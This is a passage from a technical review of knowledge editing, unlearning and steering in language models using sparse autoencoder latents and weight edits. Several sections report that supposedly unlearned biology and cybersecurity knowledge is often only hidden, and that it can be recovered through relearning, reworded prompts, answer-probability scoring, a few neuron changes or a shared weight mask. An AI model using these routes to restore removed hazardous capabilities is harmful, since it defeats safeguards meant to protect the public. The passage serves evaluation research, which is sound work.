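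In another experiment, they fine-tuned the model on either the Harry Potter books or BBC news articles, then tried to make it forget them. With the guardrail, scores on questions about the texts fell by 95% for the books and 98% for the news, but scores for reproducing passages word for word fell by only about 44% for both. Much of the text may still have been in the model, but even a model that had never seen a passage would get some of its words right. The main results don't include the model's score before fine-tuning, which would show how many. A third measure, of whether someone could still detect that the texts had been in the training data, was outside the acceptable range for both collections.

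Muhamed and colleagues also trained the models further on the biology questions. The RMU model quickly regained its accuracy. With the guardrail active both during and after this training, accuracy stayed near chance for about seven of the ten epochs. The guardrail is therefore hard to overcome with further training, at least for someone who can't switch it off. But this result doesn't show that the knowledge is gone, because the SAE continues to detect the topic and trigger the clamp. Muhamed and colleagues say the method doesn't guarantee complete removal.

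### Putting the change into the weights

Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *CRISP*, use latents to guide fine-tuning, so that nobody can undo the change by leaving out a clamp. They select latents that fire more often and more strongly on the unwanted text than on harmless text from the same field. Then they train small additions to the model's weights to minimise

α × (activation of the selected latents on unwanted text) + β × (change in hidden states on harmless text) + γ × (change in the last layer on sample sentences)

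The third term helps the model keep writing coherently about the field. The results for CRISP and the conditional clamps are as follows, with chance at 25%:

| Method | Model | Biology to forget | Questions to keep | RMU in the same study: forget / keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clamp Prime | Gemma-2-2B | 58.6% → 29.9% | 57.1% → 55.2% | 31.5% / 58.3% |
| Refusal Clamp | Gemma-2-2B | 58.6% → 27.2% | 57.1% → 53.5% | 31.5% / 58.3% |
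| Dynamic SAE Guardrails | gemma-2-2b-it | 100% → 29.6% | 100% → 99.3% | 50.0% / 99.5% |
| CRISP | Gemma-2-2B | 55.3% → 29.7% | 55.3% → 54.5% | 27.8% / 48.8% |
| CRISP | Llama-3.1-8B | 68.3% → 30.9% | 76.8% → 74.1% | 34.5% / 67.8% |

CRISP has the hardest retention test of these methods. After the edit, the model should still be able to answer school and college biology questions, while the tests for the other methods cover history, geography, computer science and ageing. A method that damaged all of the model's biology knowledge could still do well on most of those other subjects.

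Multiple-choice accuracy doesn't measure all the damage, though. On a scale from 0 to 2, the fluency of Llama-3.1-8B's writing about biology fell from 1.24 to 0.77 with CRISP and to 0.56 with RMU. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, CRISP lowered Llama's accuracy from 41.0% to 29.4% and Gemma's from 33.9% to 27.3%. Each model's accuracy on harmless computer science questions fell by one point.

CRISP's change to the model is persistent, but it may not remove the information. Training lowers the selected latents' activations on unwanted text, but it could do so by moving the information to directions that those latents don't detect. Ashuach and colleagues acknowledge that information may remain in distributed form, and they leave resistance to deliberate extraction for future work.

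### From latents to individual weights

Chen and colleagues developed FeatureEdit, a method that uses latents to identify which weights to set to zero. They invented 1,500 private facts, such as a Social Security number for someone called Alice, and wrote six questions for each. They fine-tuned the model on these facts, then tried to erase them.

FeatureEdit first finds latents that fire strongly on the facts. To find the neurons that correspond to a latent, it feeds the SAE's decoder a vector with a 1 for that latent and 0 for all the others. The output shows how much each of the layer's MLP neurons contributes to the latent. Suppose a layer has four neurons and the output is (0.9, 0.1, −0.6, 0). With a threshold of 0.5 on absolute value, the latent corresponds to the first and third neurons. FeatureEdit then zeroes some of these neurons' weights in the MLP's second matrix. Chen and colleagues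 compare it with a neuron-based method that zeroes all of a selected neuron's weights in that matrix.

It is hard to tell exactly which weights FeatureEdit changes. Chen and colleagues use a latent's number to pick a row of the matrix, but in Gemma-2 2B the matrix has only 2,304 rows, while their SAE has 36,864 latents. They also say the latents come from the residual stream after the MLP, but the decoding step requires an SAE trained on the MLP's neurons.

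| Measure | FeatureEdit | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability: private facts the model no longer gives | about 0.8 | about 0.65 |
| Generalisation: the same for reworded questions | about 0.7 | about 0.25 |
| Locality: unrelated questions answered correctly | about 0.7 | about 0.2 |

FeatureEdit does better on every measure, but it doesn't even fully suppress the facts. A reliability of 0.8 means the model still gives about 300 of the 1,500 facts when asked in the original wording. A locality of 0.7 means it gets three in ten unrelated questions wrong, which is a lot of damage for deleting 1,500 facts. Some of that damage may come from setting weights to zero, which removes their contribution to every fact that uses those neurons.

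The edit may have ruined fewer than three in ten of the unrelated answers, because this version of locality counts correct answers, not unchanged ones. If the model could answer only 80% of the unrelated questions before the edit, a fall to 70% would mean it lost one in eight of its correct answers. The neuron results suggest that the model was already getting many of the unrelated questions wrong. Without those earlier errors, the neuron edit would have ruined 80% of the unrelated answers but only 25% of the reworded private ones, which would be odd for an edit aimed at the private facts.

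Facts that a model has just learned through fine-tuning may also be easier to erase than older ones. The model learned Alice's number from a few sentences, and nothing else it knows depends on that number. The fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris probably appeared in thousands of its training documents, and the model could partly rebuild it from related facts about the city. For 15 of the 18 facts they tested, Shone and Dunlap had to change 44 to 273 neurons to make the model get the fact wrong, according to a Chinese press report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026).

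The SAEs also make it unclear whether FeatureEdit erased the private facts. If Chen and colleagues used SAEs trained before the fine-tuning, as the public Gemma Scope ones were, the SAEs could not have learned a latent for Alice's number. The selected latents would more likely stand for identity numbers in general, and damaging the model's ability to produce such numbers would look like erasing the private facts.

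An advantage of invented facts is that the model before fine-tuning never learned them, so researchers can compare the edited model with it. For older knowledge, producing a model that never learned the fact is too expensive. If the edited model still gave Alice's real number a higher probability than the model before fine-tuning did, the fact would not be gone. Chen and colleagues' measures don't include this test.

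### Old facts underneath new ones

ROME and MEMIT change the weights so that a new answer replaces an old one. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether the old fact survives editing, using facts from CounterFact in GPT-2 XL, Llama-3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B. In the paper's example, an edit makes the model say that Marie Curie discovered krypton instead of radium. After editing, the models preferred the original answer in at most 7.2% of cases.

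Holmov and colleagues then looked for weights that all the edits rely on. They found that switching off the same small part of an edited layer, between 4.5% and 15.3% of its weights, undid most edits. These are the results for facts that they had not used to find those weights (1,700 for ROME and 1,000 for MEMIT):

| Model | ROME: original answer preferred | ROME: original top prediction restored | MEMIT: original answer preferred | MEMIT: original top prediction restored |
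|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 82% | 77% | 74% | 78% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 79% | 72% | 78% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68% | 66% | 70% | 60% |

The same weights are switched off for every fact, so switching them off can't supply the word "radium" for one question and "Paris" for another. In most cases, then, the model must still have contained the original fact. In the remaining cases, the edit may have destroyed the fact or may depend on other weights. The test facts came from the same ten relations as the facts used to find the weights, so other relations might behave differently.

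Holmov and colleagues explain this by measuring how much each layer adds to the answer's score. In GPT-2 XL, the MLP that ROME edits contributes about 35 times as much as usual. Attention in later layers then picks up this signal, which outweighs the original answer. The later MLPs contribute about as much as they did before the edit. In Llama-3.2, the boost at the edited layer is smaller, but the contribution from attention in later layers again rises sharply.

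They also kept the shared weights switched off while ROME made its edits, and its success rate fell from 98% to 38%. Most edits clearly depend on these weights, but their conclusion that the weights are necessary for editing seems too strong, since more than a third of the edits succeeded without them.

These experiments do not use SAEs. SCAN and MicroEdit both leave the model's own weights unchanged, so we know without an experiment that the original fact survives.

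### Testing models that seem to have forgotten

Unlearning methods that retrain the weights have similar problems. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), a November post about a controlled Microsoft Research study, reports that models seemed to have forgotten information on standard tests, but that changed questions and strategic prompts could still make them recall it. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) gives the highest recovery rate as 84.3% of tests.

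Questioning a model isn't enough to tell whether a fact is gone or nobody has asked for it in the right way. Shone and Dunlap therefore looked inside public models that other researchers had trained to forget the cybersecurity material in WMDP. They judged that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

Multiple-choice tests usually check which letter the model picks, and by that measure some of the models were close to guessing after unlearning. Shone and Dunlap also scored the same questions by comparing the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the answers. According to 凤凰网, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the correct answer first for most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. In some models, changing a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons brought suppressed answers back to the top.

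凤凰网 describes two ways the models hide answers. In some models, text about cybersecurity triggers changes that disrupt the rest of the computation. In others, the model seems to compute the answer in its middle layers, and later layers suppress it. Shone and Dunlap compare the first mechanism to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular kind of input. Dynamic SAE Guardrails and Refusal Clamp do much the same thing openly, with latents as the trigger.

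The other nine models may have lost more of the knowledge, but a low probability for the correct answer doesn't prove it, because a strong enough disruption could lower that probability while leaving the information in the weights. Relearning is another check. In a 2024 study by Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger, cited by 凤凰网, models retrained on some supposedly deleted facts regained 88% of their original accuracy on others. The second set could not be inferred from the first, so the models must have kept much of it.

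A wrong answer doesn't prove that the fact was removed either. When Shone and Dunlap intervened on the neurons that a model used to recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, it named Borges instead of García Márquez. A model might guess a famous Latin American writer if it had never learned the author, or if the right name was only suppressed. CRISP's scores of about 30% leave the same uncertainty, because they measure only how often the model picked the right option. Comparing the probabilities of the full answers before and after the edit would be a stronger test.

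## Can latents change whether a model uses what it knows?

Many of the models trained to forget something still held answers that they no longer gave. Models that nobody has tried to edit can also fail to use facts they have stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes facts a model never learned from facts it learned but fails to recall. On the paper's benchmark, frontier models had stored nearly all the facts but still often failed to recall them. When the models reasoned before answering, they recalled a substantial share of the facts they had missed.

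An edit that changes a stored fact has to supply the new answer, so changing where the model places the Eiffel Tower takes a different vector from changing where it places the Louvre. An edit that only changes whether the model uses what it knows doesn't need to contain an answer, because the model already has it. One vector might therefore work for every question, and an experimenter can find it by averaging over thousands of facts instead of isolating one.

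### Latents for familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such a switch in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using Gemma Scope SAEs. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They dropped the names in between. For each latent, they then computed a separation score at the last token of the name:

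s = (share of known names on which it fires) − (share of unknown names on which it fires)

A latent that fires on 80% of known players and 10% of unknown ones scores 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 for players. The latent chosen to detect known names of any type was the one whose lowest score across the four types was highest. The latent for unknown names was chosen the same way, with the subtraction reversed. The known-name latent fires on "Michael Jordan", and the unknown-name latent fires on the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The best latents were in the middle layers.

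Ferrando and colleagues then steered the chat versions of the models, which have learned to decline some questions. They scaled a latent's decoder direction to about twice the length of the hidden state and added it to the hidden states at the end of the name and after the question. With the unknown-name latent, Gemma 2 2B declined nearly 100% of questions about unfamiliar names. With the known-name latent, it declined slightly less often and invented answers instead. For example, it said that Wilson Brown, a made-up player, was born on August 1, 1994.

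The figure of nearly 100% comes from questions that the model should decline anyway. For familiar names, the evidence is an example in which Gemma stopped giving LeBron James's birthplace and a test in which the unknown-name latent increased refusals in Llama 3.1 8B. The known-name latent did not reduce refusals in Llama, and the effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B than in the 2B model.

The model's answer also depends on steering strength. In one example, without steering, Gemma 2 2B invented a birthplace for the basketball player Leo Barnhorst. At a strength of 200, it declined to answer. At 500, which is within the range used in the main experiment, it incorrectly called him a soccer player.

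A refusal doesn't show that the model has lost access to a fact, since such a large push might trigger a refusal even if the model has already retrieved the answer. Ferrando and colleagues therefore also looked at the attention heads that copy facts from the name to the end of the prompt. Two of these heads in Gemma 2 2B, head 5 of layer 18 and head 3 of layer 20, promote the word "Clippers" for the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, who has played for that team. These heads attend more to familiar names than to unfamiliar ones. Adding the unknown-name latent lowered their attention even to familiar names, and adding the known-name latent raised it.

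This fits the account of recall from Geva and colleagues, in which attention picks the answer out of the subject's hidden state. If the heads attend less to "Kawhi Leonard", less of what the model knows about Leonard reaches the end of the prompt. The attention tests also used a much smaller push than the refusal tests, 100 instead of 400 to 550 in the Gemma models. Ferrando and colleagues compared each latent's effect on average attention with that of ten random latents:

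| Latent added | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-name: raised attention significantly more | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unknown-name: lowered attention significantly more | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

In Gemma 2 9B, the unknown-name latent with the highest separation score failed almost every comparison, while the second-highest passed nine of ten. So a high separation score doesn't guarantee a large effect. Attention scores don't measure how much recall suffers. A more direct test would be to add the unknown-name latent to prompts about familiar names, in a model that never declines to answer, and count the correct answers.

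### Memory or the supplied text

Many applications give a model retrieved passages along with the question. If a passage places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it conflicts with what the model learned in training, and the model's answer can follow either one. *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (Zhao, Devoto and colleagues, 2024) introduced SpARE, which uses latents to steer the model toward either source.

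SpARE starts with questions whose passages contradict the model's memory and sorts them by which answer the model gave. It encodes the hidden state at the last token of each prompt, then measures how much each latent's activation Z reveals about the choice Y:

I(Z; Y) = Σ P(z, y) log [P(z, y) / (P(z) P(y))]

SpARE ranks latents by the mutual information between a latent's activation and whether the model follows the passage or its memory. This is zero if the activation reveals nothing about which one the model follows. In each layer, SpARE keeps the top latents that together account for a set share of the layer's total mutual information. A latent counts as a text latent if it is more active on average when the model follows the passage, and as a memory latent otherwise. In Gemma-2-9B, SpARE selects about 400 latents across six layers.

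To steer towards memory, SpARE reduces the text latents and raises the memory latents:

z⁻ = min(z, c) for text latents

z⁺ = max(m − z, 0) for memory latents

h′ = h + α W_dec (z⁺ − z⁻)

Here c is a text latent's average activation when the model follows the passage, m is a memory latent's average activation when the model follows its memory, and α sets the strength of the edit. For example, a text latent with z = 3 and c = 2 decreases by 2α, and a memory latent with z = 1 and m = 4 increases by 3α. Steering towards the passage swaps the two roles.

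The edit keeps the reconstruction error. When Zhao and colleagues decoded the edited latents and used the result instead of the original state, accuracy fell to nearly zero.

They tested SpARE on two datasets with altered passages, NQSwap and Macnoise, using Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Averaging their exact-match scores over the models and datasets gives:

| Method | Steered to memory: answers from memory | Steered to text: answers from text |
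|---|---|---|
| No steering | 22% | 54% |
| ActAdd | 30% | 58% |
| SEA, nonlinear version | 19% | 61% |
| CAD | 33% | 66% |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 34% | 59% |
| SpARE | 40% | 81% |

ActAdd and SEA edit hidden states without an SAE. CAD, a contrastive decoding method, compares the model's predictions with and without the passage.

Zhao and colleagues report that SpARE improves on methods that edit hidden states by 10% and on contrastive decoding by 15%. These are absolute percentage points, and Zhao and colleagues don't explain how they averaged them. The figures are close to SpARE's lead of 9 points over ActAdd when steering to memory and 15 points over CAD when steering to the text. SpARE leads SEA by 20 points when steering to the text, but leads CAD by only 6 when steering to memory.

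SpARE depends on measuring how active each latent already is. When fixed amounts replaced z⁻ and z⁺, editing the same latents had almost no effect. Using only the added part did worse than no steering, and using only the removed part produced neither the passage's answer nor the remembered one. Zhao and colleagues take this last result as a sign that SpARE effectively removes the original behaviour. But a model that had only stopped following the passage should have answered from memory at least sometimes, so the edit probably disrupted the model's ability to answer at all.

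### Steering with fewer latents

A latent can have high mutual information just because it is active at the same time as another latent that affects the answer. In *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma-2-9B with single latents and found that some corrected more answers than all of SpARE's latents in the same layer.

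The KPI method starts with the ten highest-ranking text latents in each layer. It increases each one's activation separately and records the five latents that increase most in that layer and in each later one. This gives a graph of which latents activate which others. Latents that many others activate are candidates for steering. KPI then finds the layer where steering with a single candidate corrects the most answers, and keeps the best-connected latents in that layer and the layers before it. It selects 8 to 15 latents in total and adds their decoder directions at the last token of the prompt.

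On questions where the models had ignored the passage, KPI made them follow it 67% of the time on average, compared with 57% for SpARE. This is a gain of 10 percentage points, or 18% in relative terms, which is the figure Zhang and colleagues report. More than half of the gain comes from one of the six combinations of model and dataset, Gemma-2-9B on Macnoise, where accuracy was 43% with SpARE and 76% with KPI. The average gain across the other five was less than 6 points.

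KPI may do better than SpARE because it uses fewer latents, dropping unhelpful ones, or because it edits better layers. In layers 23 to 25 of Gemma-2-9B, every latent KPI selects is also on the list Zhao and colleagues published for SpARE. KPI's other latents are in layers 26 to 28, which SpARE doesn't edit. Zhang and colleagues themselves attribute SpARE's low score on Macnoise to its choice of layers. Running SpARE on KPI's layers would help separate the two explanations.

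KPI does much less damage, though:

| Test | No steering | SpARE | KPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions where the passage and memory agree | 99–100% | 77–95% | 95–99% |
| FaithEval, two Llama models | 48–52% | 11–22% | 58–61% |
| FaithEval, Gemma-2-9B | 52% | 51–60% | 61% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), Llama-3-8B | 38% | 32–33% | 33–36% |
| General knowledge (MMLU), edit applied at every token | 64–70% | 23–30% | 60–67% |

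In FaithEval, whole passages are written to support a false answer, rather than just having a name swapped. SpARE had learned from simpler datasets and transferred poorly to FaithEval, where both Llama models followed the passages less often with steering than without it. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question, models steered with SpARE at every token wrote fragments of web addresses.

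Zhang and colleagues steered only towards the passage, which makes a model use its stored knowledge less. The evidence for steering towards memory is still SpARE's 40% result. The two methods also differ in how they steer. KPI works by only adding latents, an approach that failed for SpARE. Zhang and colleagues found in early trials that removing latents was less effective and harder to control.

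Neither method determines which source to trust, but latents can flag some answers that depart from their source text. Xiong, He and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a detector on the latents of Llama2-7B and 13B. Given one answer that contradicted or went beyond its source text and one that didn't, the detector ranked the two correctly 84% to 90% of the time. It doesn't check whether the source text itself is right.

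### Restoring recall after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't know can make it worse at recalling facts it does know. Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026), in *MoRFI*, tested whether latents can reverse this. They fine-tuned three models on seven sets of questions of equal size, in which the share of unfamiliar facts ranged from 0% to 100%. At the middle layer, they looked for latents whose average activation rose or fell steadily as this share increased. A latent had to pass in each of 1,000 random resamplings of the questions. They then tried steering with each of these latents in the model trained only on unfamiliar facts:

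| Model | Accuracy after familiar facts only | Accuracy after unfamiliar facts only | The latter with the best single latent | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.3% | 17.8% | 23.8% | 39% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 36.0% | 19.1% | 22.7% | 21% |
| Mistral 7B | 31.9% | 15.7% | 21.9% | 38% |

Most of the accuracy gain carried over to new questions, even though picking the best of hundreds of latents would normally exaggerate it. Steering the top latents raised accuracy by an average of 21.2% in relative terms on a separate test set, compared with 23.0% on the questions used to choose the steering strengths. Steering latents that showed no trend during fine-tuning mostly lowered accuracy.

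The model trained on familiar facts also gave 72% to 87% of the answers that steering recovered. (The last column of the table estimates a different quantity, the share of lost recall that returned.) Steering used the same vector for every question, and one vector can't contain all those answers, so fine-tuning had probably left some of the facts in place but made them harder to retrieve.

However, most of the recovered answers came from a few relations, usually country, capital and country of origin. For one Llama latent, country of origin accounted for more than half of the recovery. These questions have few likely answers, so steering the model towards the right kind of answer could raise accuracy by improving its guesses. The model trained on familiar facts might also get many of the same questions right by guessing. Neuronpedia's descriptions of two of the Llama latents mention places,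 which fits this explanation. Checking whether steering recovers rare countries as well as common ones would help test it.

The steering also pushed the latents well past their levels in the model trained on familiar facts, so it didn't simply undo the effect of fine-tuning. Dimakopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show that these directions caused the forgetting.

### Access compared with single facts

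There is better evidence that latents can control whether a model uses what it knows than that they can control single facts. The known-name and unknown-name latents work across four kinds of name, and the MoRFI latents help with questions that weren't used to choose them. SpARE beat every non-SAE method that Zhao and colleagues tried. But latents were at best barely better than neurons at changing one attribute of a city, and DAS beat both.

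Changing which knowledge a model uses is easier than editing a fact. SpARE switches a model between two available answers, one in the passage and one in the model's memory. An edit that changes Paris's country but not its language has to separate two closely related facts about the same city.

Latents also seem to be better at stopping a model from using what it knows than at helping it do so. The unknown-name latent reliably produced refusals in Gemma 2 2B, while the known-name latent had a small effect there and no effect on refusals in Llama. SpARE got models to follow the passage about twice as often as it got them to answer from memory, and the best MoRFI latents restored at most two fifths of the lost accuracy. This may be because disrupting any one step of recall is enough to block an answer, but producing one requires every step to work and the model to have stored the fact.

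The evidence that SAEs are needed for this kind of control is weaker. SpARE's baselines don't include DAS or any other method that learns the best direction from the results of interventions, and none of these studies tested an SAE with a random encoder or decoder. For a switch that needs only one or a few directions, a supervised method might work just as well.

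## Why do edits miss related facts and damage unrelated ones?

If an edit places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model should also place the tower in Italy and leave its completion date alone. Weight editors often fail at both. Cohen and colleagues ran the first RippleEdits tests in 2023 with ROME, MEMIT and MEND, a method that trains a second network to turn an ordinary fine-tuning step into a narrow edit. Average scores ranged from 38% to 66% across models and sets of facts. These are the results for GPT-2 XL:

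| What the question tests | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| A direct logical consequence of the edit | 39% | 27% | 29% |
| The edit plus a fact about the new answer | 17% | 38% | 35% |
| The edit plus a fact that leads to the subject | 14% | 38% | 39% |
| Another fact about the subject, which should stay the same | 34% | 38% | 39% |

The last row is the most surprising. The test uses only questions the model answered correctly before the edit, so an editor that did nothing would score 100%. After ROME's edits, the model answered about six in ten of these questions wrongly, although ROME does little damage to other subjects on CounterFact.

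When an edited model fails a question, it usually doesn't give the original answer. In a sample of 200 failures after ROME edits to the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the model gave the original answer in 20.5% of cases, no real answer (such as "a mystery") in 45%, and a different wrong answer or unrelated text in 34.5%.

Cohen and colleagues also tried leaving the weights unchanged and starting the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact. This beat ROME by 29 points on LLaMA. The model can evidently work out many consequences of a fact it has just read, so weak reasoning can't fully explain why it misses them after a weight edit.

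Scores were even lower in the first tests on MQuAKE, whose questions chain several facts. Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-J could recall 88% of the edited facts after ROME and 96% after MEMIT, but its accuracy on the chained questions fell from 40.5% to about 7% with either method. Letting the model write out its reasoning raised accuracy to 19.9% for ROME and 11.8% for MEMIT.

Newer models handle related questions better after an edit, but they still get many wrong. Jeong, Sun and colleagues (2025) report in *STEAM* that ROME edits to Llama 3 8B succeed 100% of the time on the edited prompt and 42.8% of the time on questions that need a further step of reasoning. For GPT-J, an older model, the success rate on those questions is 32.4%.

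Jeong and colleagues also looked at how the model represents an edited fact. For an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to London, they collected facts with the answer "London" that the model already knew, such as the city the Thames flows through, and compared the hidden states at the last token of each prompt. From the middle layers on, the hidden states for the edited fact followed a different path from those for the known facts. The probability of the answer rose gradually across layers for known facts, but for edited facts it jumped in the middle layers and then levelled off. They conclude that the edit works as a shortcut to the new word and bypasses the model's usual recall.

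STEAM tries to correct this by adding a term to ROME's search for a new vector:

average over layers 13 to 17 of [1 − cos(h, φ)]

Here h is the hidden state for the edited fact, and φ is the average state for up to 64 known facts with the same answer. The term pulls h towards φ. It raised the score on multi-step questions from 32.4% to 37.0% for GPT-J and from 42.8% to 45.9% for Llama 3. These gains are small, so the separate path may explain only part of the problem, or matching an average state may not be enough to remove that path. The cosine measurements also lack a useful baseline, which would be the similarity between φ and the state for a known fact left out of the average.

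All of this evidence comes from weight edits and prompts. SCAN and MicroEdit don't report scores on RippleEdits or MQuAKE, and STEAM's comparison of hidden states doesn't include SAE-based edits. RAVEL tests SAE latents, but it counts every change to another attribute as damage, even one that should follow from the edit.

### What should change if Paris moves to Japan?

Suppose an edit makes the model say that Paris is in Japan, meaning that the city itself is now there. Someone then asks four more questions about Paris:

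| Question | Before | Wanted after | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | Europe | Asia | All of Japan is in Asia |
| Currency | Euro | Yen | The country determines the currency |
| Main language | French | French or Japanese | A city can keep its language when its country changes |
| Mayor | The current mayor | The same person | The edit says nothing about who runs the city |

Paris is likely to be a hard case because many other facts depend on where it is. When Cohen and colleagues edited GPT-J with ROME, the model got 53.8% of the logical consequences of the edits right for randomly chosen subjects but only 5.5% for popular ones.

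### Several routes to the same fact

One might expect an edit to work best at the layer where the model stores the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. They used causal tracing, which restores clean values in a noisy run, to measure how much each layer contributes to the right answer. They then edited each fact with ROME at various layers and measured success as

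(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the new answer. At layer 6, ROME's usual layer in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing and success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success. Adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

Those two percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, because ROME scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last, leaving very little variation for tracing to explain. The paper's other experiments, which included fine-tuning and tasks such as erasing a fact, provide better evidence. In those, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

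Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what several other layers contribute. If so, those other layers still hold the old fact, and the model could give the old answer to a question that relies on them. This fits the later finding that switching off a small share of an edited layer's weights restores most original answers. Later layers might also compensate for an edit by contributing more of the old answer, but Hase and colleagues didn't measure this.

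*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues in reply that the value of localisation depends on how it is done. It argues that tracing a fact back from the output tends to find the components that extract the fact and put it in the form the question requires. A question in another format may use different components, and retraining can repair the original ones. In its tests, edits were more robust when made where the model first looks the fact up. This is compatible with the result from Hase and colleagues, who mainly tested whether an edit takes effect, while *Mechanistic Unlearning* tested whether it survives a change of format or further training.

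Redundancy also makes experiments on latents harder to interpret. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that ablating a latent may have no effect even if the model normally uses it, because another route supplies the same information. They also describe the opposite error, using a counterexample from Aleksandar Makelov and others in which an edit changes the answer through a route the model doesn't normally use.

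Suppose, for example, that the first number in a hidden state records the country, but no later layer uses it. The second number is normally 0, but a positive value would make later layers produce the answer "Japan". Paris is (1, 0) and Tokyo is (3, 0). DAS copies only the part of the difference between them that lies along a learned direction. If that direction is (0.71, 0.71), the difference of (2, 0) becomes (1, 1), and Paris moves to (2, 1). The model now outputs "Japan", but its ordinary record of the country may be stored elsewhere, in which case questions that use that record would still get answers based on France.

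For Paris, the model might derive the euro from "France", or it might have learned directly that people in Paris pay in euros. If it learned this directly, an edit to the country would leave the currency unchanged. In GPT-2 small, DAS could change the country without changing the continent, so that model probably doesn't need the country to answer "Europe". This separation earns a high RAVEL score, but it would also make the model miss a consequence of the edit. The language may depend more on the country, since no method clearly separated the two in Llama2-7B.

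### Edits at the wrong layer or token

A question such as "Which country is the tallest building in the world located in?" takes two steps. The model has to get from the description to the Burj Khalifa, then from the Burj Khalifa to its country. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* used ROME to edit either the first or the second fact in such chains, at four different layers of GPT-J:

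| Layer edited | First fact edited: recalled on its own | First fact edited: two-step question | Second fact edited: recalled on its own | Second fact edited: two-step question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5% | 28.3% | 79.7% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 89.6% | 22.5% | 72.1% | 6.7% |
| 15 | 72.5% | 14.2% | 52.6% | 8.9% |
| 20 | 31.7% | 3.3% | 28.1% | 10.0% |

Edits to the first fact, which building is tallest, work best in early layers. If an edit makes the Eiffel Tower the tallest building but only takes effect at layer 20, the layers that would look up the tower's country may already have run. Edits to the second fact, the building's country, work best in later layers. The question never names the Burj Khalifa, so the model has to identify the building before an edit to its country can apply, and that happens after layer 5.

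Late edits also generalise poorly to rewordings, which explains some of the decline in the first-fact results. Dividing the two-step score by the score for the edited fact alone roughly corrects for this. From layer 5 to layer 20, the ratio falls from 0.31 to 0.10 for first-fact edits and rises from 0.05 to 0.36 for second-fact edits, so depth seems to matter even after the correction. Hase and colleagues found that ROME works at almost any layer, but that result was for the edited prompt, where the model doesn't need to use the new answer in another step.

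One remedy is to write the same fact into several layers. With copies in six layers, average accuracy on two-step questions rose from 16.1% to 31.6%. All of the gain came from edits to the second fact, where accuracy rose from 3.9% to 39.8%, while accuracy after edits to the first fact fell slightly. However, writing to several layers also did much more damage to neighbouring facts. In a separate test on 100 CounterFact records, the share of these facts for which the model still preferred the original answer fell from 76.3% to 17.0%, and the model's generated text became much more repetitive.

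The choice of token matters as well as the choice of layer. The hidden state at "Paris" doesn't depend on the question that follows, so an early edit there adds its full vector whether the question is about the mayor or the country. Gradient descent found that vector by making "Japan" more likely, so the vector may push the model towards "Japan" even when the answer should be a person's name. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* reports that models edited with ROME tend to give the new answer whatever the context. This tendency would also help explain why ROME damaged so many other facts about the same subject in RippleEdits.

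To answer the currency question with "yen", the model has to get from Japan to its currency, which it can do only if "Japan" appears early enough and in a form that later layers recognise. A late edit at "Paris" may have no effect because attention has already copied the city's attributes to the end of the prompt.

An edit at "Paris" also can't affect the answer to a question that doesn't name the city, such as "What currency is used in the city where the Louvre stands?", unless the model works out the name early enough. SCAN would probably miss that question too, because it identifies edited facts by the latents at the end of the subject's name.

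A reversed question gives the edit's new answer and asks for the subject. If the new answer is Japan, for example, the question might ask for a city in Japan. According to *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, published editors for left-to-right models gain less than three points on the reversed questions in the BAKE benchmark. The paper's editor works on diffusion models, which can attend in both directions, and writes each fact both from subject to answer and from answer to subject. This raised accuracy on the reversed questions from 22.4% to 63.2% in LLaDA-8B and from 20.3% to 83.6% in Dream-7B. So edits can work on reversed questions, at least in diffusion models, if the editor writes the reverse direction separately.

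### Latents that fire without controlling the answer

Choosing an edit based on which latents fire adds another source of error. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, looked for latents that predict when Gemma 3 1B and 4B will get a multiple-choice question wrong. They trained classifiers on the activations of up to 1,000 latents at the last token of the prompt. Given one wrong answer and one right answer, the classifiers told them apart about 72% of the time.

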